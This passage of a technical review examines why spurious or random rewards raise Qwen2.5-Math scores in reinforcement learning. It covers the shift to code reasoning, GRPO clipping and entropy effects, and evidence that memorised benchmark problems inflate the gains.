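| Majority vote | +27.0 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | +24.2 | +24.1 |
| Random | +15.6 | +21.4 |
| Format | +22.0 | +13.8 |

Sampling error on MATH-500 is about two points, so the gaps of about three points between neighbouring rewards are weak evidence that one reward is better than another. The gains are far too large to be sampling error, but Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that this paper and others like it report starting scores that are too low, which would inflate every gain in the table.

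Whether the random or the format reward ranks higher depends on when training stops. The random run improved slowly and was still improving after 150 steps, while the format run lost about eight points in the second half of training. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* gives earlier figures from one of the co-authors, which also put format (+19.8) ahead of random (+15.8). The 13.8-point gain usually quoted for the format reward is therefore lower than its peak gain.

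These results contradict the theory based on $J$, which predicts that coin-toss rewards cause only drift and that incorrect labels lower accuracy. Training on correct labels raised accuracy by only 5.0 points more than training on incorrect labels, and by 7.7 points more than training on coin-toss rewards. Random rewards given with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1% also raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, at different speeds. When the probability was zero, every response got the same reward and the model did not change.

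The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with every reward, but random rewards took more than 100 steps to help it and added only 4.9 points on AMC.

### Most gains vanish on a newer test

Training with the correct answer key raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score by 15.3 points, compared with 10.3 for the format reward and 10.2 each for the incorrect and random rewards. On AIME 2025, the correct key produced a clearly larger gain than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

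On a 30-problem test, 10.2 points equals about three problems and 4.5 points equals between one and two. Shao and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each problem, which reduces sampling noise but not the noise from having so few problems. They warn that differences below about two points may not be significant.

The difference between the two years still matters, because the 2025 problems were written after all the models in the study were released. Shao and colleagues speculate that these problems are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining, so rewards that only draw out existing knowledge no longer help. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes such unreliable results to contamination. Either way, the large gains from spurious rewards appear on problems that were public before the model was released.

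### Most other model families do not benefit

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight other models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, clearly improved on MATH-500 and AMC with every reward except the random one. The two OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with the correct answer key. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with the correct answer key and with majority votes, which are often right, but not with the spurious rewards. Across the Llama and OLMo 2 models, scores mostly stayed flat or fell with spurious rewards.

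Two published methods also gave consistent gains on Qwen models but often none on the other models. One method trains on the model's own majority votes on test questions, and the other trains on a single worked problem. Shao and colleagues did not tune the settings extensively for each new model, so poor settings might explain some of the failures.

Some Qwen models also gained little. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, barely improved even with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues suspect that the earlier training had already produced the available gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* found that random rewards did produce large gains in some OLMo 2 checkpoints from partway through training.

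Shao and colleagues recommend testing new reward methods on several model families. In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, they also recommend training on spurious rewards as a control. If a new reward adds 20 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, rewards assigned at random may add as much. The revised abstract states that the gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

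### Solving problems in Python without running it

Shao and colleagues read Qwen2.5-Math's solutions to find out what set it apart. Many used code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code followed by the code's supposed output. When asked for the distance between two points, the model wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, which was correct in every digit, and then correctly simplified the answer to $3\sqrt{13}$.

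The model could also get the output wrong. When converting 999 to base six, it wrote a suitable program but gave the result as 4323 instead of 4343. It correctly converted 1000 using similar code. When Shao and colleagues reworded the question as one about counting 999 objects with the digits 0 to 5, it answered correctly in prose. They suspect that the model saw many solutions with code during pretraining and uses code when a question resembles those examples. Their evidence is a handful of examples, not a systematic test.

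They then counted how often each model's MATH-500 responses contained code before training, and compared accuracy with and without it.

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

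The June 2025 preprint gives 28.0%, 29% and 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the model's overall score of 49.4%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, OLMo2-7B and the two Llama instruct models never wrote code.

Responses with code are correct more often than responses without it in the two Qwen2.5-Math models, and less often in the other two. The evidence for those last two is limited, since the 61.5% comes from 39 responses and the 40.0% from only 10. The comparison also doesn't show that using code makes answers right or wrong, because a model may choose code for certain kinds of problem.

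Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either format rewards or incorrect rewards raised the share of its responses that contained code to about 90% within 15 steps, and accuracy rose with it. With random rewards, the share grew more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

### Which problems improved

Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems by whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code before training and after 150 steps. The table gives the net number of additional problems solved, calculated from their percentages.

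| Style before and after | Ground truth | Majority vote | Format | Incorrect | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, then code | +36 | +68 | +83 | +71 | +64 |
| Prose both times | +62 | +29 | +8 | +18 | +16 |
| Code, then prose | +32 | +14 | −2 | +4 | +7 |
| Code both times | +14 | +24 | +21 | +28 | −9 |
| Total | +144 | +135 | +110 | +121 | +78 |

Problems on which the model switched from prose to code account for 58.3% of the gain on average. The share is 82% for random rewards, 75% for format rewards, 59% for incorrect labels and 25% for the correct answer key.

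The model trained with the correct key also used code more often at first, but then gradually less. At step 150, it used code on 237 of the 500 problems, fewer than before training, and 82% of its prose answers and 74% of its code answers were correct. Only 28.0% of the untrained model's prose answers were correct, so training must have improved something besides the choice between code and prose. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns "real knowledge" from accurate rewards, though it might also have become better at using what it already knew.

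Qwen2.5-7B, whose code answers were worse than its prose answers, switched from code to prose instead. Problems where it made this switch account for 93.9% of its average gain under the rewards that shifted its style, which included rewards based on incorrect labels as well as those based on the correct answer key and majority votes.

A switch in style doesn't prove that the style caused the improvement, because training may have fixed another fault at the same time. In the run with random rewards, the model answered 33 problems in prose throughout, and the number of those it solved rose from 15 to 31, so a switch to code can't explain that rise.

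### Encouraging code

A more direct test is to change how much code the model writes and see whether its accuracy changes too. Shao and colleagues first did this without training, by making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Usual MATH-500 score | Score when starting with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
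| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 18.6% |

The results mostly match the earlier comparison of code and prose. The exception is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which never wrote code on its own but gained 10 points when made to write it.

They also trained the models with a reward for any response containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in over 99% of its responses. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the prompt, while the other models improved little. Essentially the same reward caused Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs to collapse. Their conditional advantage could explain the difference, since code accompanies correct answers in the Qwen2.5-Math models.

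### Forbidding code

If code fully explained the gains, they should disappear when the model can't use code. Shao and colleagues tested this with compound rewards, which required a response to meet the original condition and avoid the word "python". They compared these with the original rewards over about 60 steps.

When code was not allowed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved with the format reward. With incorrect labels, it improved as much on MATH-500 as it had when code was allowed, and it still improved on AMC and AIME, but less than before. It also still improved with correct labels.

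So code seems necessary for the gain from the format reward but not for most of the gain from incorrect labels. When code was allowed, 59% of the incorrect-label gain came from problems where the model switched to code, but the model could evidently reach a similar score without it. The 59% figure therefore overstates how much the gain depended on code.

The format and incorrect rewards had made OLMo2-7B-SFT worse, but it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively once those rewards excluded answers containing code. Excluding code provides a useful training signal for this model because its code answers are usually wrong.

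The same method can't cleanly test the random reward. If the reward required both a successful coin toss and no Python, prose responses would earn it half the time and responses with code would never earn it. The reward would then depend on whether the model used code, so it would train the model to stop writing code.

### Why incorrect labels can help

Shao and colleagues offer two reasons why training on incorrect labels may help. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so a response that matches one may contain mostly sound reasoning. For example, a solution might set up a counting problem correctly but overlook one case at the end. Incorrect labels may also work like the format reward, because a response can match a label only if the checker can find an answer in it.

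The format explanation has some support from Zhu and Kang, who found that rewarding only a boxed answer raised pass@1 by at least as much as training entirely on wrong labels. But the compound rewards suggest that incorrect labels do more than encourage readable answers, because forbidding code removed the gain from the format reward but not the gain from incorrect labels.

Results from Qwen2.5-7B are further evidence that the incorrect labels contain useful information. The model used code in 92.2% of its responses before training, so reinforcing its most common approach would have increased its use of code. Training on incorrect labels instead made it use code less often, and it was more accurate without code. This is consistent with the idea that a model needs some competent reasoning to match a plausible wrong answer.

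Some of the supposedly wrong labels may also have been correct, as Zhu and Kang found in a similar dataset. After they removed the correct answers, training on wrong labels gave a MATH-500 score 9.0 points lower than training on correct ones, compared with 5.0 points lower in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different settings, so correct answers among the wrong labels may explain only part of the difference.

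### How much of the gain code explains

The accuracies before training allow a rough estimate. Suppose training with random rewards changed only how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code, from 65.0% to 95.6%, and left its accuracy with code at 60.9% and without it at 28.0%. The new score would be

$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5$$

That is a gain of about 10 points, roughly half of the 21.4 points observed. Even if every response used code, the gain would be 11.5 points. The prompt that forced Python gave a gain of 15.0 points.

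Neither figure isolates the effect of code. The calculation assumes that problems the model first solved in prose would be as easy to solve in code as the others. The prompt may have helped for other reasons, since a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the score further, to 68.8%. The placeholder text might have led the model to use more code or avoided some problem with the default prompt.

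Shao and colleagues present code as a case study, not a complete explanation, and identify repetition as another factor. Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama or OLMo 2 models, but their answers that include code often avoid this. Rewarding any response in which no string appeared more than ten times raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, while other models gained little or got worse. Part of the apparent benefit of code may therefore come from avoiding repetition.

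Random rewards favour no kind of response on average, so knowing why code helps would not explain why training on them makes code more common. Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO's clipping rule favours whatever the model already tends to do, but Chen and colleagues dispute this.

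## Ablations and theory of how random rewards can move a model

Shao and colleagues proposed in June 2025 that GRPO's clipping rule causes the gains from random rewards, but they left the exact mechanism to future work. Chen and colleagues rejected that explanation in December 2025, partly because Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, still attributes the gains to clipping.

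### Why the updates should cancel out

Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO penalises some responses whenever it reinforces others, because it subtracts the group's average reward. When rewards are random and most of the reinforced responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are correct too. Random rewards therefore can't help simply because most of the rewarded responses happen to be correct.

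Without clipping, a token contributes the gradient $A\nabla\rho$, where $A$ is the response's advantage and $\rho$ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its earlier one. The expected advantage is zero and the coin toss is independent of the response, so

$$E[A\,\nabla\rho] = E[A]\;E[\nabla\rho] = 0$$

A single run still drifts, because the coins in each batch favour some responses by chance.

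### How clipping adds a bias

Clipping breaks this balance because a token's gradient becomes zero once its ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$ for a positive advantage or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ for a negative one. Let $\mu$ be the probability of a positive advantage times its average size. Negative advantages then contribute $-\mu$, since the two contributions must cancel.

| Ratio | Gradient if $A>0$ | Gradient if $A<0$ | Average over coin tosses |
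|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho < 1-\varepsilon$ | $A\nabla\rho$ | 0 | $+\mu\nabla\rho$ |
| Between the limits | $A\nabla\rho$ | $A\nabla\rho$ | 0 |
| $\rho > 1+\varepsilon$ | 0 | $A\nabla\rho$ | $-\mu\nabla\rho$ |

Once a token's probability has risen or fallen too far, only pushes in the opposite direction remain. (In the 2025 preprint's combined formula, the inequality in the last case is reversed and should read $\rho > 1-\varepsilon$. The final result is correct.) The first update on each batch does not have this bias, since every ratio is still 1.

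On its own, this bias only pulls probabilities back towards their earlier values. Shao and colleagues argue that it also favours tokens that were likely to begin with, because the limits are proportional to the starting probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks an increase. A token that starts at 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, above which updates only push it down.

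The rare token also has a lower limit, 0.016, below which it receives only upward pushes. The example therefore doesn't prove that rare tokens become less likely overall, but two details of the formula suggest that they do. The logarithm of the probability must change by 0.18 to reach the upper limit and by 0.22 to reach the lower one, so equal random movements cross the upper limit first. The gradient of $\rho$ is also proportional to $\rho$, which makes the downward push at a ratio of 1.2 one and a half times as strong as the upward push at 0.8. As rare tokens become less likely, common tokens become more likely, because the probabilities must add up to one.

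The idea builds on an observation about training with correct rewards. Interconnects quotes the DAPO paper, which found that the upper clipping limit makes it hard to raise the probability of unlikely "exploration" tokens. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises that limit to encourage exploration.

If the account is right, clipping should make every model do more of what it already tends to do. That helps only when the common behaviour is also the more accurate one, as code reasoning is for Qwen2.5-Math. Shao and colleagues give this as the reason random rewards do little for Llama and OLMo 2 models.

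### Runs without clipping

Shao and colleagues tracked the average probability that the policy gave to the tokens in its own responses. This probability rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

They removed clipping in three ways. One was to switch it off in the code and keep the usual eight updates per batch. The other two made only one update per batch, either by using all 1,024 responses at once or by sampling responses to 8 problems instead of 64. With a single update, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

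In the initial comparison, the model trained with clipping gained about 21 points and wrote more code, while none of the models trained without clipping did the same within 650 steps. Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different random seeds. The runs with clipping improved consistently, while those without it showed no meaningful improvement on average. Results varied widely among the runs that switched clipping off directly, and some of these runs reached high accuracy.

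The runs with one update per batch stayed steady, but they are weak evidence for the clipping account because they also made an eighth as many updates per step. They made as many updates in 650 steps as a normal run makes in 81, and the normal run with random rewards was still improving after 150. Switching clipping off in the code is the fairer comparison, and some of those runs still improved. Shao and colleagues suggest that noisy updates from groups of 16 responses may have reinforced a useful habit by accident.

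### Random rewards with other algorithms

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards in 2025 to test training algorithms. The true gradient is zero under random rewards, so an algorithm that follows it should leave accuracy unchanged on average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, follow the true gradient closely. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others in the group, while REBEL adjusts the policy so that changes in log-probability match differences in reward. Both left accuracy flat under random rewards and raised it only under correct ones.

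PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to what they call heuristics, such as clipping and normalisation. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues also attribute the published gains to evaluation artefacts.

Normalisation alone can't produce a bias under coin-toss rewards, because the expected advantage is still zero after dividing by the group's standard deviation, so clipping is the likelier source of any systematic effect. Oertell and colleagues also ran GRPO on a problem with two equally good choices and no language model. GRPO favoured whichever choice was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without clipping, did not. This result supports the direction of the bias that Shao and colleagues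 describe, but not their claim that it reliably improves mathematics scores.

The two groups' language-model runs are hard to compare. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues used a fifth of the learning rate, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. Smaller steps trigger clipping less often, and a short limit can cut off solutions before they reach the answer.

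### How often clipping takes effect

Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment with Shao and colleagues' main settings, including the model, training problems, learning rate and clipping limit. They say their prompt differs because it asks for a boxed answer, but the default prompt that Shao and colleagues list also asks for one.

Some of their runs with clipping got worse, while runs without it often improved. They also tried stricter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500 whatever the limit. If clipping caused the gain, we might expect stricter clipping to change it. But the final score is a poor test of this, because runs could reach the same ceiling at different speeds.

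Clipping also affected very few tokens. It was active on about 0.1% of them on average and never on more than 0.2%, compared with a usual rate of just under 1% or less in GRPO training. Chen and colleagues used the average rate to compare two parts of the training objective for a response. The raw term, $N$, is what the objective would be without clipping, and the correction, $C$, is the change that upper clipping makes to it. Under their assumptions,

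$$\frac{E|N|}{E|C|} \ge 17.15$$

They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. The ratio depends on the clipping rate, and the same formula gives about 12 at the peak rate of 0.2%.

### Small steady pushes and large random ones

The bound compares the sizes of the terms but not their directions. Under random rewards, the raw term is large in each update but averages zero, so its effects largely cancel over time. A bias from clipping would push the policy the same way each time. After $n$ updates, random pushes of size 1 add up to a typical distance of $\sqrt{n}$, while steady pushes of size 1/17 add up to $n/17$. These distances are equal after 289 updates, or about 36 training steps at eight updates per step. After 150 steps, the steady pushes would have moved the policy about twice as far as the random ones.

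This calculation assumes that the whole clipping term pushes in one direction, which the bound doesn't establish. If only a tenth of it does, the steady pushes would take about 29,000 updates to catch up, far more than any of these runs had. So with a ratio of 17, clipping could be either important or negligible.

The comparison also concerns the value of the objective, whereas training follows its gradient. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.21. Clipping lowers its value in the objective only from 1.21 to 1.20, but removes its gradient. The few clipped tokens may also have a disproportionate effect on training. Most tokens in a response have a probability close to 1, and an update changes them little. A token with an initial probability of 0.02 can change much more, and it is also the kind of token that reaches the upper clipping limit soonest.

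Averaging gradients over many independent sets of coin-toss rewards for the same responses would make it easier to judge how clipping affects the direction of training. The random part of the average would shrink as the number of sets grew, making any consistent effect easier to see.

### Clipping and entropy

Chen and colleagues agree that clipping has a systematic effect, but they think it acts on the policy's entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

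$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of option $a$. With two options, entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely, 0.42 when the split is 85 to 15, and 0.10 when it is 98 to 2. A low-entropy policy gives similar responses each time, and a high-entropy policy gives more varied ones.

In Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Their theory predicts an effect even without clipping. For a policy that chooses between two options with probabilities $b$ and $1-b$, the expected change after one small update is approximately

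$$-c\,\eta^2\left[1 + (1-2b)\ln\frac{b}{1-b}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ is a positive number that depends on the group size. Entropy falls if $b$ is between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises if the policy is more lopsided. Chen and colleagues estimated the corresponding quantity for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training questions, using 64 responses to each. For 358 of the questions, the policy was lopsided enough for entropy to rise, which fits their runs without clipping.

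The effect depends on $\eta^2$, so it is consistent with a zero expected gradient, which describes only the part of the change proportional to $\eta$. Random changes that cancel out in the policy's internal scores may not cancel out in its probabilities, because the function that converts scores to probabilities is curved. Random rewards can therefore change a policy systematically even without clipping, though not necessarily towards correct answers.

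Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) separate the effects of the two limits in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that when one token dominates at each position, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. This condition often holds in practice. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, before reinforcement learning, one token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of the positions they examined. By contrast, random rewards left entropy roughly constant in a model with untrained weights, whose choices are almost uniform.

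With both clipping limits set at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. This supports Shao and colleagues' claim that clipping affects all models, not just Qwen2.5-Math.

Park and colleagues also measured the effect of clipping on a single update. They copied a Qwen2.5-3B model and its optimiser state after the first update, then made the second update using real rewards and different clipping settings. Applying both clipping limits lowered entropy by about 0.0009 compared with no clipping. A thousand reductions of that size would total 0.9, more than the entropy of a fair coin toss. The reductions must shrink as entropy runs out, but a tiny effect per update can still become large over a run.

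### Whether lower entropy improves accuracy

Lower entropy alone doesn't explain the gains. Entropy also fell in the Llama and OLMo models, although Shao and colleagues found that random rewards rarely helped those families. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME contests. Clipping lowered entropy in that experiment, but accuracy fluctuated without improving much. In one of their runs without clipping, accuracy and entropy rose together. They conclude that entropy and performance have no direct causal relationship.

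That conclusion is too strong. The experiments show that lower entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for higher accuracy, but it could still help a model whose most common responses are also its best ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that concentrating the policy can help a strong model on easy problems but can reinforce mistakes on hard ones.

This is close to Shao and colleagues' account, in which clipping makes common behaviour more common and the result depends on whether that behaviour is accurate. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a learning signal. Clipping provides no information about which answers are correct, but it can still raise accuracy if correct answers are already the most common. The clipping account can't explain improvement in runs without clipping.

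### Gains in stronger models

Chen and colleagues also tested two stronger models: QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. With random rewards and clipping, both improved steadily early in training on past AIME problems. Without clipping, the distilled Llama rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on the DeepScaleR problems. Around step 150, its gradients grew out of control and accuracy dropped sharply. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, even with clipping.

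These results show that the effect isn't confined to Qwen2.5-Math. They are less convincing as evidence against memorised answers as the explanation, because the paper describes the Llama family as uncontaminated in one passage but says in another that the distilled Llama's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

To explain why stronger models benefit, Chen and colleagues calculate how much useful signal a group loses when coin tosses replace correct rewards. They take each correct response's reward minus the group's average and add up these differences. With a perfect verifier and $n$ correct responses in a group of $G$, the total is $n(G-n)/G$. They call the shortfall from this total "damage". Its average and variance are

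$$E[\text{damage}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}(\text{damage}) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

The table applies these formulas to groups of 16.

| Correct responses | Signal from a perfect verifier | Average damage | Average signal left | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |

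Chen and colleagues infer that strong models suffer less damage and are therefore more likely to improve. The damage is smaller for a model with 14 correct responses than for one with 8, but only because a perfect verifier would have given the stronger model less signal. In every row, the average damage equals the entire signal, so on average no signal remains to push either model towards correct answers.

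They also prove that, for models that are mostly right, false negatives cause more of the damage than false positives, because there are more correct responses to reject. This imbalance doesn't create an upward push either.

The variance formula is more useful because it may explain why Chen and colleagues saw smoother accuracy curves in models that started near 70% than in those near 50%, where the noise is greatest. But the formula is symmetric, so a model with 2 correct responses out of 16 should be as steady as one with 14. It therefore doesn't explain why weak models become unstable on very hard problems.

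### How noise could improve most runs

Random updates can raise accuracy in more than half of all runs without favouring correct answers. Suppose that Qwen2.5-Math-7B only chooses between code and prose, and that its accuracy with each stays at the measured 60.9% and 28.0%. It starts with code in 65% of its responses. Without clipping, the coin tosses are equally likely to push the log-odds of code, $\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$, up or down by the same amount. A standard result for such random walks gives the chance that code reaches 95% before it falls to 5%:

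$$\frac{0.62 + 2.94}{2 \times 2.94} \approx 0.61$$

Here 0.62 is the starting log-odds, and ±2.94 are the log-odds at 95% and 5%. In about 61% of runs, accuracy would rise from 49% to 59%, and in the rest it would fall to about 30%. Average accuracy across all runs would drop slightly, to 48%.

That pattern could explain why Chen and colleagues often saw improvement in runs without clipping, while Shao and colleagues found none on average. It also fits the report in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards can succeed in one run and fail in another from the same checkpoint. But a shift from prose to code accounts for only about half of the gain with clipping, and Chen and colleagues' successful runs reached about 70%, well above the model's original accuracy when it used code.

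## Tests for memorised benchmarks and mismeasured baselines

A switch to code reasoning explains about half of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from random rewards. Some of the rest may come from how researchers measured the model. If the model memorised MATH-500 problems during pretraining, reinforcement learning may only make it recall them more often. If the test prompt lowered its starting score, part of the gain only reverses that drop. Both explanations have good evidence but are hard to separate, because the prompt that lowers the score also hides what the model has memorised.

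### Completing a problem from its opening words

*Reasoning or Memorization?*, from July 2025, tests for memorised problems by giving each model the first part of a problem and counting how often it writes the rest word for word. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

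The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly. Minerva Math is a set of 272 problems from 2022, and the version of LiveMathBench used here dates from May 2025.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
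| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B must have seen many of the problems in MATH-500, because no model could guess the exact wording of the missing part in half of them. The test is less reliable when the missing part is short. Llama-3.1-8B can't have seen the AIME 2025 problems, but it completed 10% of them when given 80% of each, presumably because many end in stock phrases.

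The researchers also checked whether the models could answer truncated problems correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly from the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 72.2% from the full text. It solved 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems from the full text and also 4 from the first 40%. On AIME 2025, it solved 5 from the full text and none from the first 60%.

The paper contrasts the 53.6% with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but that model answered only 1.6% of the complete problems, so its score had almost no room to fall. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better control. Its score fell from 43.6% to 15.0%, about a third of its original value, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters of its score.

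A right answer to a truncated problem doesn't prove that the model memorised the answer, because it may have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it. A low completion rate doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated either, because later training can suppress its tendency to continue a text. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly, but Qwen3-14B, the version trained as an assistant, completed only 7.4%.

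Contamination alone isn't enough to produce the gains either. Qwen2.5-7B could complete a fifth of MATH-500, yet Shao and colleagues found that random rewards did not clearly help it.

### Training on arithmetic that cannot be memorised

To see what spurious rewards do when there is nothing to recall, the same researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which they named RandomCalculation. It takes whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and combines them in up to 20 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One of the five-step problems is

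$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

The answer is 8586.00036544592. A model would rarely match so many digits, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost always be zero. The researchers used a continuous reward instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For the problem above, an answer of 8586 gets a reward of 0.9998 even though it omits the middle term, and an answer of 8000 still gets 0.47.

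They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, with separate runs for five-step and ten-step problems. With correct rewards, its average reward rose steadily and passed the best of 16 responses from the untrained model. With random rewards, or rewards for matching a common wrong answer, the five-step runs improved slightly and erratically, and the ten-step runs barely improved. With inverted rewards, which are high for bad answers and low for good ones, performance quickly collapsed.

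*Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that the gains on MATH-500 come from memorised problems rather than strong mathematical ability. It argues that if ability were the cause, the same rewards should also work on problems the model has not memorised.

The continuous reward is not the main weakness in this comparison, because a coin toss does not depend on the answer. The random-reward run would have trained the same way with a right-or-wrong checker. The continuous reward does affect how to read the results, which measure how close the answers were rather than how many were correct.

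The bigger problem is that the tasks differ. A model may be able to solve a competition problem but fail because it chooses a poor method or formats its answer badly. Random rewards could then help by making better methods or formatting more common, but such changes won't let a model calculate a long decimal that is beyond its ability. Results on RandomCalculation therefore show that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but these rewards could still help a model solve competition problems that are already within its ability.

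The paper's other evidence for memorisation has the same weakness. The model assigned high probabilities to the digits in its MATH-500 answers but much more varied ones to the digits in its ten-step arithmetic. Clipping favours tokens that are already likely. But the answer to an easy problem is also likely once the model has written out a correct solution, whether or not it has seen the problem. The model's responses also changed less during training on MATH-500 than on arithmetic. With random rewards, the overlap between old and new responses was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on arithmetic. With correct rewards, it was 0.56 and about 0.2, so most of this gap comes from the tasks, not the rewards.

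New competition problems make a closer comparison. Spurious rewards added little to AIME 2025 scores in Shao and colleagues' runs. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports a marginal gain on LiveMathBench, where the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. That suggests the training fixed something unrelated to the rewards, such as the answer format. But these benchmarks are also much harder than MATH-500. Without training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 7% of LiveMathBench and 72.2% of MATH-500, so it had far less hidden ability for training to bring out. A cleaner test would use new problems as easy as those in MATH-500.

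Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, come closer to such a test. They studied several surprising results in reinforcement learning, including claims that rewards need not be very accurate. They used tasks from KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles with unfamiliar rules, on which Qwen and Llama models did well without any sign of contamination. They conclude that such results don't require contamination but depend on whether the model is already good at the task. Random rewards have also raised some OLMo 2 checkpoints' scores on newly generated arithmetic, where memorised answers can't be the cause. Gains from random rewards therefore don't always require contamination, though it may still explain much of the gain on MATH-500.

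### Tracing answers to particular layers

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model has 28 layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between words, and researchers often treat the MLP as a store of learned facts. The study compares the original model with a version that Shao and colleagues trained on spurious rewards. It labels a problem "leaked" if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and "stable" if the model got it right both times.

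The researchers copied internal activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original then gave the trained model's answers. Copying from the MLPs worked better than copying from attention. It worked well up to layer 20 but much less well from layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a memorised answer, and that layers 21 and 22 adapt the model's internal representation to it.

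They then restored the original MLP weights in some of the trained model's layers. The table shows accuracy on the leaked problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
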